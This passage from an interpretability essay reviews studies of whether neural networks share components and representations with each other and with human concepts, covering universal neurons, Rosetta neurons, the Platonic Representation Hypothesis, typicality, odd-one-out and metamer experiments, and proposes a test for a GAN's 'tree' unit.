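Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled cut-off exists, and the count depends heavily on which one is used. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) used a similar measure on five copies of GPT-2 Small. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.3% of neurons passed at a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. None of these cut-offs requires close agreement. For example, if two neurons are each on for 1% of tokens, and 60% of those tokens are the same, their correlation is about 0.6.

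The universal neurons tend to be inactive on most tokens and strongly active on a few, as expected of neurons that track one thing. The most common kind responds to a particular word or piece of a word. Others respond to single letters (18 of the 26 letters have such a neuron), to plurals or negation, or to a topic such as places in Canada or Japan. Some respond only to the current token's position in the text.

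Many of the neurons shared across the five copies of GPT-2 respond to recognisable categories, but some of those categories come from GPT-2's design. All five copies receive text already split into the same tokens, so a shared neuron for a single token is weaker evidence of a natural concept than a shared neuron for Canada.

Some universal neurons are also better described by their effects than by the text that activates them. One raises the scores of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years. Another hardly affects which token GPT-2 ranks highest but makes its predictions less confident. Others reduce an attention head's effect by directing its attention to the first token of the text. A neuron can therefore recur in every training run without corresponding to any property of the text that people would name.

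Nandan and colleagues found that universal neurons appear early in training, and that more than 80% of them are still universal at later checkpoints. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others had little effect. If this result holds, GPT-2 Small could do without about 94% of its neurons, which would be remarkable and needs an independent check. The universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Since the neurons for single words are mostly in the first two layers, much of the damage may come from the model losing its ability to tell words apart.

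### Units shared by GANs and image recognisers

In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Amil Dravid, Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues searched for shared units in a more varied set of networks. They used three GANs (BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL) and five image recognisers, some trained with labels or captions and some without.

A GAN can't take a photograph as input, so the team had each GAN generate 1,600 pictures and ran the recognisers on them. They resized the units' grids of activations to match and computed the correlation between every GAN unit and every recogniser unit, over all pictures and locations. A pair counted as a match if each unit was among the other's five closest. Here is an invented example that requires each to be the other's single closest:

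| | Recogniser unit 1 | Recogniser unit 2 | Recogniser unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN unit 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| GAN unit 2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| GAN unit 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Only GAN unit 1 and recogniser unit 1 match. GAN unit 2 is also closest to recogniser unit 1, but recogniser unit 1 is closer to GAN unit 1.

To find units common to more than two networks, the team kept the GAN units that had a match in every recogniser, then grouped those that did nearly the same thing. This typically left around 50 concepts per set of pictures. The method needs no list of labels, so it isn't limited to concepts that a segmenter can label. It found noses and ears, but also contours, shading and skin tone. When the team generated new pictures to match one unit's activations, they found that it tracked the colour red, although it could have been mistaken for a hat detector.

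The shared units also gave some control over the generated images. Changing their activations directly left visible flaws in the images from large GANs, so the team instead searched for a latent vector that produced the desired activations. This method emptied a glass of beer in one image and removed trees from a landscape in another. These examples suggest that the units matter for their concepts, but *Rosetta Neurons* does not measure side effects.

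The main weakness is that the matches also lack a chance baseline. Dividing every correlation in the table by ten would leave the same two units matched, with a correlation of only 0.08. If the correlations between two equally large networks were unrelated random numbers, about half of the units would still have a mutual closest partner. Requiring a match in all five recognisers is a much stricter test, but without a baseline it is hard to know how strict.

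Networks may also learn the same concepts because they share training data. BigGAN, StyleGAN-XL and four of the five recognisers trained on ImageNet. For ImageNet's class of tench, a freshwater fish, the shared units covered the fish but also a person's head, hand and shirt, presumably because people photograph tench when they catch them. Networks can thus agree because of how people take photographs. In one picture of a dog, a StyleGAN-XL unit and its match in a recogniser were both active where the tongue would normally be, although the tongue wasn't visible, so both were wrong by the human concept of a tongue.

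### Matches in larger models

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), a sequel, adds the missing baselines. The researchers matched neurons between language models from different families, including GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, with up to about 30 billion parameters. Two neurons counted as a match only if each was the other's closest match over about 10 million tokens. When the researchers scrambled the positions in one model's activations, so that the two models' activations came from different places in the text, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Untrained networks also had few matches. The number of matches grew steadily with model size for trained models on the same text, but not in either baseline.

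In trained models, the number of matches grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have three to five times as many shared neurons, but the proportion of its neurons that are shared would fall to between a third and a half of the smaller model's.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a version of superposition. They assume that the importance of the *r*-th most important feature is proportional to *r*^(−β), with β above 1, and that the network has limited capacity to keep features apart. They also assume that giving a feature a cleaner neuron helps less the cleaner the neuron already is. The best division of capacity then gives clean neurons to a number of features proportional to *N*^(1/β), where *N* is the number of neurons. If β is 2, a hundred times as many neurons give only ten times as many clean features,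 and the rest stay mixed in ways that differ between networks. The model fits the data well, but it assumes that separately trained networks share one ranking of features, so it can't be evidence that they do.

The shared neurons were also easier to interpret. In image recognisers, GPT-5.4 judged whether the 20 pictures that activated each neuron most had one visual feature in common. As model size increased, the proportion of neurons that passed this test rose for shared neurons and fell for the others. The pictures that activate a neuron most can be misleading about what it detects, as they were for the GAN's ceiling unit, but that problem affects both groups.

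A more exact test used one neuron in Pythia 6.9B to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. The neuron had a match in OPT and seemed to respond to JavaScript. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selections that were correct with the share of JavaScript functions found, was 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. For this category, the shared neuron's selections match people's labels almost exactly. However, this is one chosen example, and programming languages have much sharper boundaries than trees.

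The new study also extends the comparison to diffusion models, for which the comparison in *Rosetta Neurons* had failed. The *Rosetta Neurons* team suspected that the noisy picture entering each step determined the result more than any unit did. The new study used diffusion models that produce a picture in a single step, and these did share neurons with image recognisers.

### Comparing sparse autoencoders

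Matching single neurons misses any feature that lies along a direction across many neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan et al., 2024) therefore compares sparse autoencoder latents between language models. Nandan and colleagues describe the result as significant alignment of features across models.

This kind of agreement score needs a lower reference point, such as the score for randomly paired latents, to allow for chance matches. It also needs an upper one, which comes from training two SAEs on the same model with different seeds. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found a 30% overlap between seeds for Llama 3 8B. If SAEs for two different models shared 25% of their latents, the models might be almost as similar as the method could detect. The upper reference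 point depends on the kind of SAE, since ReLU SAEs were more stable across seeds than TopK ones.

*SharedSAE* (2026) instead trains one dictionary for several language models. This avoids matching latents afterwards, but it gives the models common entries by design. To test whether the models share features, one would have to check that the common dictionary reconstructs each model's activations about as well as a separate dictionary does. According to *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026), dictionary methods assume that a sparse set of underlying concepts gives rise to every kind of data. If so, shared concepts are an assumption of the method as well as a possible finding.

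### The same geometry with different components

Two networks can also agree on which inputs are similar, without having any component in common. Suppose network A has one unit for an object's size and one for its colour, and network B has the two mixtures from the earlier rotation by 45 degrees:

| Object | A, unit 1 (size) | A, unit 2 (colour) | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
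| Large blue | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Small red | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Large red | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Every pair of objects is the same distance apart in both networks. For example, the large blue object and the small red one are 1.41 apart in each. But neither unit in B tracks size alone, and A's size unit has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in B. In a layer of 3,072 independent neurons, a random rotation would also preserve every distance, but each neuron's correlation with its best match would typically fall below 0.1.

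Conversely, if 1% of the neurons in two networks match perfectly and the rest have nothing in common, the distances may hardly agree, because they depend on all the neurons. So evidence about overall geometry can't replace evidence about components, and only evidence about components bears directly on whether a concept can be isolated.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about convergence concerns the geometry of networks' representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with pictures and text as shadows of the same world.

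To compare a vision model with a language model, they give pictures to one and the pictures' captions to the other. For each item, they find its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and compute the share that the two lists have in common. Here is an invented example with five items and *k* = 2:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | pine, lawn | pine, door | 0.5 |
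| Pine | oak, lawn | oak, door | 0.5 |
| Lawn | oak, pine | oak, pine | 1 |
| Door | window, pine | window, oak | 0.5 |
| Window | door, lawn | door, oak | 0.5 |

The average is 0.6, only slightly above chance. With *n* items, random neighbours would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here.

The real comparison used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and *k* = 10, so the score expected by chance was about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest score was about 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 reflects noise or major differences. More detailed captions gave higher scores, so some of the gap may come from what the captions leave out. In a separate comparison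 of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike.

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised world in which every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one text. It covers models that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. In such a model, the inner product of the vectors for observations *a* and *b* approaches

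log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))] + constant

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that the two occur together. Swapping each picture for its text doesn't change these probabilities, so a vision model and a language model of this kind end up with the same inner products.

Rotating all of a model's vectors leaves every inner product unchanged, so even in the idealised world the result guarantees only that models share the same geometry, not the same components. The result doesn't cover GANs or GPT-2, which train on different objectives, and the comparison of vision with language models didn't include either of them.

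### Calibrated scores and larger samples

Critics have asked how much of the measured trend comes from the method. Huh and colleagues scored each pair of models by comparing many pairs of layers and keeping the highest value. Larger models tend to have more layers, so there are more chances of a high score. If the scores were independent random noise, the best of 100 would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the increase from comparing more layers is probably smaller than this.

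In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores for randomly paired inputs. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the trend with model size then largely disappeared for measures of overall geometry, including centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items. The trend remained for measures based on nearest neighbours, but even there the models increasingly agreed only on which items were close, not on how close they were. Gröger and colleagues call this narrower claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

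Huh and colleagues had themselves reported a very weak trend for CKA. Their reason for not relying on it was that CKA counts agreement about unlike things, such as how similar an orange is to Bill Gates, which may not matter much. This is a fair defence of the nearest-neighbour measure, but accepting it means dropping part of the original claim, because a model of reality that different networks shared should also include the distances between unlike things.

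Sample size also matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated the comparison with up to a million pictures and captions, and the link between a language model's skill and its agreement with a vision model weakened as the collection grew. One possible reason is that a small collection tests only coarse categories. An oak's nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures may just be the few other trees. A million pictures include thousands of trees, so the oak's nearest neighbours in a vision model might be trees with the same light and viewpoint, while those in a language model might be trees of the same species or in the same location.

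Researchers are still working out what the models share. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measures shared structure with minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the items. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that, on the models it examined, this mostly reflects agreement on the links between each item and its single nearest neighbour. This is expected because a minimum spanning tree always includes those links. The models also agreed on the other links more often than chance, but larger models were not shown to agree more.

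*The Concept of Representation in ML* objects that no alignment score can settle what the models represent, because Fodor's puzzle about the dog and the horse in poor light remains even if two models agree perfectly. It recommends studying how a system uses its representations in a task. Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that AI researchers often set out to imitate human reasoning. If networks do converge on human-like representations, this may be partly because people chose the designs, the data and the tests.

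## Comparing model concepts with human concepts

Networks that agree with each other may still disagree with people, so a test of human-likeness has to include human judgements. A human-like component, as defined earlier, must cover the same cases as the human concept, including odd ones, and relate to other concepts in the same way. A test can also check whether the component has the same typical members. For example, people consider an oak a better example of a tree than a palm.

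A component can meet one of these standards and fail another. It could sort every photograph correctly and still respond more strongly to palms than to oaks. People also disagree with each other, so one can't reasonably expect a model to agree with them more than they agree with each other.

### Trees and what people call trees

*[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses which concept of a tree a model would learn from human text. People use some procedure to decide whether a thing is a tree, and a good enough papier-mâché copy can fool them. Internet text mostly records the results of that procedure, so a model that predicts the text benefits much more from modelling the procedure, including its mistakes, than from having a concept of what is actually a tree.

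The post describes "actually a tree" as whatever people would settle on after studying trees for as long as they thought worthwhile. The post also says that they might never settle, or might settle on the wrong thing, so this second concept may not be well defined.

The argument also applies beyond text and seems at least as strong for a GAN. Photographs show only what trees look like, so a papier-mâché oak that looks real in photographs would have the same effect on training as a real oak.

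A component that copied people's mistakes would count as human-like by the standard used so far. This matters more for alignment, where the worry is that a system will optimise for whatever convinces people. The main hope in the post, which is close to Wentworth's view, is that some abstractions are universal enough for "actually a tree" to be useful to the model too. But the post predicts that models' concepts will drift further from human ones as the models become more capable. One commenter suggested that training on live human feedback would force a model to connect human concepts to the real world. The reply was that the feedback comes from the same procedure, which the papier-mâché tree still fools.

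The experiments below use people's ordinary judgements, so they can only test for the concept that people apply in practice.

### Neurons and similarity ratings

The closest agreement with people comes from a study of relations between concepts. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for the neurons in a language model that respond to a concept and compared these sets of neurons with people's ratings of how similar two words are. The method has four steps:

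1. Have a language model write sentences about a concept, such as "cat". Take 400 of them and 1,000 sentences about other concepts.
2. For each neuron, measure how well its activation alone separates the two groups. The measure is average precision, for which 1 is perfect and a neuron with no information would score about 0.29, the share of sentences that are about cats.
3. Call every neuron that scores above 0.5 an "expert" for the concept.
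4. For two concepts, divide the number of experts they share by the number of neurons that are experts for either.

If "cat" had neurons 1 to 4 as experts and "dog" had neurons 3 to 6, the two concepts would share two of the six neurons, for a similarity of 0.33.

Across 1,000 word pairs, the rank correlation between this overlap and people's ratings was 0.70 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for one with 1 billion and 0.79 for one with 12 billion. Agreement between people was 0.84. The usual method, which takes the cosine between the two words' activations in the last layer, reached at most 0.25. Fedzechkina and colleagues used GPT-2 only to choose settings and to check that different samples of sentences gave similar experts, which overlapped by about 0.8.

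They also looked for hierarchies. In the largest model, 42% of the experts shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also experts for "animal". The figure ranged from 32% for occupations to 76% for sports, compared with less than 15% in two baselines.

The agreement is impressive, but some of it could come from the wording of the sentences. A text about cats often mentions dogs, so neurons that respond to single words such as "pet" could produce much of the overlap. Random weights aren't enough to produce the agreement, since there was no significant correlation at the first checkpoint, when training had barely begun. Comparing the vocabulary of the two sets of sentences, without any network, would show how much the neurons add.

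When a model relates concepts much as people do, individual concepts can also be harder to isolate. If "cat" and "dog" are similar because they share experts, switching off the experts for "cat" will probably affect "dog" as well.

### Categories and their typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested the other two standards: which cases a category covers and which of its members are typical. It used three classic experiments, by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. Together they include 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how good an example each item is. An orange is a typical fruit, for instance, but a squash is not. The study covered more than 40 models, including GPT-2.

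The team sorted each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match between clusters and categories with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the word embeddings that enter the first layer and about 0.55 for the best layer. BERT, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

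How closely the categories match is uncertain, though. An appendix table lists scores for the initial codes by model and experiment, and most are below 0.15, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. The table may be faulty, because it also contains negative values for normalised mutual information, a related measure that can't be negative.

For typicality, the team took the cosine between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated it with the human ratings:

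| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, initial codes | −0.03 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 Medium, layer with the best clusters | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| BERT, initial codes | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

Word2Vec is a much simpler method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. According to the original table's caption, higher human scores mean *less* typical, so a negative correlation would indicate agreement, but the text treats positive correlations as agreement. This discrepancy hardly matters for GPT-2 because its correlations are so close to zero.

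Shani and colleagues conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure. Their result may instead reflect that cosine similarity is a poor measure of that structure in GPT-2. Cosine similarity also did badly in Fedzechkina's study, even though expert neurons in the same models came close to the level of agreement between people. GPT-2 also splits each item into 2.3 tokens on average, so its initial codes often stand for fragments of words. Repeating the typicality test with expert neurons would help decide between the two explanations.

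The study also claims that language models group things more efficiently than people do. It scores a grouping *C* of the items *X* by

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + distortion

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is the number of bits that the group reveals about which item it is, and the distortion is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Lower is better, and the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories.

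An invented example shows why they would. Suppose a model places six animals along a line:

| Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Trout | Salmon | Eel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Grouping the animals as people do, into three birds and three fish, gives *L* = 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. Putting the penguin with the fish gives a lower value, *L* = 0.92 + 0.92 = 1.83, because the distances come from the model, which placed the penguin near the fish. The clustering method searches for groups with low distortion in that same space, so the comparison favors its groups over people's categories. The result shows that the two groupings differ, but it is weak evidence that people trade efficiency for richer meaning.

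### Choosing the odd one out

Similarity can also be measured without words. In the largest experiment of this kind, 12,340 people saw sets of three pictures of objects and chose the one least like the others, making 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects. Shown a lime, a tennis ball and an orange, someone who thinks of fruit would choose the ball, while someone who goes by colour might choose the orange.

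In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used these choices to find out which properties people share with VGG-16, an image recogniser trained on ImageNet's labels. From the network's activations on 24,102 pictures of the same objects, they computed the odd one out in 20 million groups of three. They then fitted a small set of dimensions to each collection of choices, 68 for people's and 70 for the network's. A weighted sum of the activations in the network's last hidden layer explained more than 75% of the variance in each of its dimensions, so each was close to a direction in that layer.

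Object similarities for people and for VGG-16 correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually across the other pairs. Raters who didn't know where a dimension came from classed most of the human dimensions as semantic, such as "food". They classed far more of the network's dimensions as visual, such as "round", or as a mixture of the two.

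One of the mixed dimensions was "green and organic", which is roughly what Hobson suspected the tree unit of representing.

Even dimensions that looked the same covered different objects. The network's animal dimension was low for some pictures of animals that were high on the human one, and it was high for cages, mesh and natural objects that aren't animals. Cages may score high because some photographs show animals in them. Only an object-by-object comparison with human choices revealed these differences. In the usual checks, people could label the dimension from its top pictures, and pictures that a GAN generated to maximise a dimension fitted the labels.

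Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, gave the same task to three versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They fed each version photographs with some added noise. In each group, they took the two pictures with the most similar activations as the pair, leaving the other as the odd one out. The score is odd-one-out accuracy, which *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) defines as the share of groups in which the network's choice matches the human one.

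| | Odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 43.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 45.3% |
| Stable Diffusion Turbo | 45.5% |
| Best possible, given disagreement between people | 67.2% |

The table uses each generator's best layer, and even these scores are only about a third of the way from chance to the human ceiling. The generators do about as well as networks trained only on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset.

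A learned linear transformation of the activations improved the match substantially, so more of the human structure is present than the raw similarities show. But the improved match was only slightly better than that of networks trained on much less data. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the generator may store the relevant properties in a nonlinear form, or that generating images doesn't require similarities that match people's.

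### Shape and texture

Researchers also often use a set of 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the percentage of decisions that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. People average 96%, while most image recognisers classify by texture.

Generators seemed much more human-like. A generator that takes written prompts can also classify a picture, by rating which caption fits it best. With this method, *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports a shape bias of 99% for Google's Imagen, 93% for Stable Diffusion and 92% for Google's Parti.

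Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation for Imagen's result. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture before the network processes the picture. The team shrank or blurred the input to a version of CLIP, which doesn't generate pictures and had a shape bias of 60%, and this was enough to account for Imagen's advantage. CLIP's errors also fell more often on the same pictures as people's errors. Error consistency, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.28 to 0.37 with blurring, compared with 0.31 for Imagen.

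A network can therefore score as more human-like on this test without any change to its concepts. The score also ignores every picture that the network classifies by neither shape nor texture. If a network classified 96 of the 1,200 pictures by shape, 4 by texture and the other 1,100 as something else, its shape bias would be 96%, the same as a person's.

Comparisons between recognisers and generators usually mix up the training objective with differences in design and data. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied only the objective. Their networks learn a joint probability for a picture *x* and its label *y*, which splits into two parts:

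log *p*(*x*, *y*) = log *p*(*y* | *x*) + log *p*(*x*)

The team trained the networks both to recognise objects and to model the pictures themselves. A number *α* sets the balance between these two goals, from 0 for pure recognition to 1 for pure generation. The team then compared the networks with people on six tests, including judgements of similarity and gloss, shape bias, and which parts of a picture people find informative. The networks always matched people best at an intermediate value of *α*, often around 0.5.

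If the result extends to GANs, training without labels may make them somewhat less human-like. But at *α* = 1 the objective doesn't include the labels, so poor results are expected on tests that require naming an object. The networks are also not GANs, and the one for ImageNet worked on pictures that another network had already compressed.

### Model metamers

Researchers choose the odd cases in the texture test, so the test can reveal only mismatches they thought of. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used the network to generate them instead. A model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activations as a natural picture or sound at some stage of a network. To make one, they recorded the activations for a photograph, then changed random noise step by step until its activations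 matched. They then asked people which of 16 kinds of object the metamer showed.

Every metamer of an oak should look like an oak if the stage keeps the information people use to recognise one. If the stage kept only the total amount of green in a picture, for example, a lawn could be a metamer of an oak.

The first experiment had 22 participants and five image recognisers, and the second had 21 participants and five recognisers trained on more data. People recognised metamers made from early stages, but they did little better than guessing on those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The networks still classified them correctly. Because a metamer matches the original photograph across a whole stage, any unit, direction or probe that reads from that stage gives nearly the same value for both pictures.

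Four networks that had learned without labels gave similar results. Training on pictures with altered textures, which increases shape bias, didn't make the metamers more recognisable, so a network can do well on the texture test but badly on this one. Training on pictures altered to fool the network did make them more recognisable, but people still did much worse on them than on photographs.

Other networks also tended to fail on the metamers that people couldn't recognise. Much of the mismatch therefore seems specific to each network, rather than the result of networks converging on a shared non-human concept.

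The test is demanding because a tree component could match people's judgments on every photograph ever taken and still fail by responding to some pattern of noise. This may not matter much for monitoring a system in ordinary use, but it does matter if something searches for inputs that maximise the component, because the search can end in such a pattern.

The networks in these experiments recognise or encode their input, so the results may not carry over to generators. A recogniser can discard information that doesn't help it name an object, even if a generator would need that information to draw one. The test doesn't apply in this form to a Progressive GAN's generator, because two latent vectors that give the same activations at some layer would also produce identical pictures. Researchers could run the test on the discriminator or on a diffusion model, since both take pictures as input.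 Mahner's result may not carry over to generators either, because the animal dimension that responds to cages is in a recogniser.

### Objects that a GAN leaves out

GANs can also fail to cover a human concept by leaving out some of its members. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) used a segmenter with 336 classes to compare 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 photographs. A Progressive GAN trained on churches drew too few people, cars and fences, and one trained on bedrooms drew too few people, cushions, carpets and lamps.

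They measured the difference between the two collections as a single distance, based on the average area of each class and how those areas vary together. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for the older WGAN-GP, 85.2 for the Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. StyleGAN still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

To examine individual pictures, the team took photographs that contained the missing objects and searched for activations that would make the GAN's later layers reproduce each photograph. If the later layers can't draw an object from any activations, the whole generator can't either. The method rebuilt the GAN's own pictures almost perfectly, but when it rebuilt a photograph with a large human figure, it left the figure out entirely. The search stayed close to activations that the early layers would normally produce, so the later layers might still be able to draw a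 figure from more unusual ones.

This qualifies Wentworth's argument that the discriminator would punish a crude concept. The discriminator judges one picture at a time, and a church with nobody in front of it looks perfectly real. The best possible discriminator gives a picture the score

*D*(*x*) = *p*data(*x*) / (*p*data(*x*) + *p*gen(*x*))

where the two terms are the probabilities of the picture among the photographs and among the GAN's output. Suppose 20% of the photographs contain people, and a GAN never draws people but is otherwise perfect. Its pictures are then 1.25 times as common in its output as in the photographs, so they score 1/2.25 = 0.44, only slightly below the 0.5 for a perfect GAN. A green blob in place of a tree hardly ever occurs in photographs, so it would score close to 0. The pressure to draw trees well is therefore much stronger than the pressure to draw every kind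 of tree. If bare trees are rare and hard to draw, a GAN could leave most of them out and have a unit that represents "tree" perfectly in its own pictures, but covers only part of the human concept.

### A test for the tree unit

Hobson's objection could be settled by a test in which being a tree and being green vary separately. It needs four groups of pictures: green trees, bare trees, green things that aren't trees, and pictures with neither. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are a unit's average activations for the four groups, in that order, then

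tree effect = ½[(*a* − *c*) + (*b* − *d*)]

green effect = ½[(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)]

interaction = *a* − *b* − *c* + *d*

Each hypothesis about the unit predicts a different pattern:

| The unit responds to | Green tree | Bare tree | Green non-tree | Neither | Tree effect | Green effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Green things | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
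| Green trees only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Anything that is a tree or green | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Half tree, half green | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |

All five hypotheses predict 1 for green trees and 0 for pictures with neither trees nor anything green. If most trees in the church pictures are green and most green things in them are trees, a high match with "tree" is compatible with all five.

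A GAN produces images rather than taking them as input, so the test has to use bare trees that the GAN draws. One could generate many images of churches, have people rather than a segmenter sort them into the four groups, and measure each unit's activation at the location of the tree or green object. The green non-trees should include painted doors and cars as well as lawns and hedges, because otherwise a unit for foliage would be mistaken for a unit for green. If the GAN draws too few bare trees to fill a group, that is also evidence about its concept of a tree.

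The experimenter should then switch the unit off and measure the area of the trees and the colour of the grass separately, using random units as a control. Switching off a tree unit should remove both bare and green trees but leave the lawn green, whereas switching off a unit for green should turn the lawn grey but leave bare trees standing. The experimenter should also switch off all 20 tree units together, because the set can separate trees from green even if no single unit does.

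Bau and colleagues' results for the church GAN don't divide the pictures in this way, so the dispute about that GAN remains open. Of the studies discussed here, Mahner and colleagues' comes closest to such a test. They changed the colour, shape or background of objects in pictures and checked whether VGG-16's dimensions changed as their labels predicted. The dimensions mostly did, but VGG-16 recognises pictures rather than generating them. Wang's sentences in which Mary's name occurs twice apply the same principle to GPT-2, because they separate the giver from the repeated name.

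### Concepts without names

Most methods that match components to concepts start or end with a word, which affects what they can find. For example, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 12,288 latents on the output of a network that turns sentences into lists of numbers for search. They kept the latents whose directions were most distinct, then gave GPT-4o-mini the ten sentences that activated each one most. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label if it found a common theme and otherwise marked the latent "Unlabelable". Most latents got a label.

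A latent can have a label without matching a human concept. One latent, labelled "Rosetta & Rose Entities", was active on sentences mentioning translation software called Rosetta and a school called Rosemont. Another was active on sentences mentioning Ajax the football club, Ajax the ship and Ajax the Greek hero. A person can describe what the sentences in each group have in common, but would rarely group them except by spelling.

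A missing label is even harder to interpret. Suppose a network has 1,000 components, of which 400 follow properties that people have words for, 300 follow properties without a name and 300 follow nothing in particular. A perfect labelling method would label the first 400 and leave the other 600 unlabelled. The researchers could truthfully report that every labelled component matches a human concept, but they couldn't say whether human concepts make up 40% of the network's concepts, which would be true if all 600 unlabelled components followed nameless properties, or 57%, which would be true if only 300 did. The letterbox unit in the GAN shows that unlabelled components can follow real regularities, and "mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT show that a concept can look absent only because the researchers tried the wrong words.

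To count concepts that have no name, researchers can look for components that recur in other networks, as Dravid and colleagues did. They can also show people examples that do and don't activate a component, without asking for a word, and test whether those people can sort new examples. People who learned to do this would share the category with the network even if they couldn't name it.

The odd-one-out experiment gives a rough idea of how common such cases are, because its dimensions were derived from choices and labelled only afterwards. Raters found it unclear whether about 7% of the human dimensions and 9% of VGG-16's were visual or semantic. Some of the features people use to compare objects are therefore hard to put into words, and a component without a clear name may still be human-like. However, the method favours dimensions that people can interpret, because it requires each object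 to have only a few dimensions and allows no negative values.
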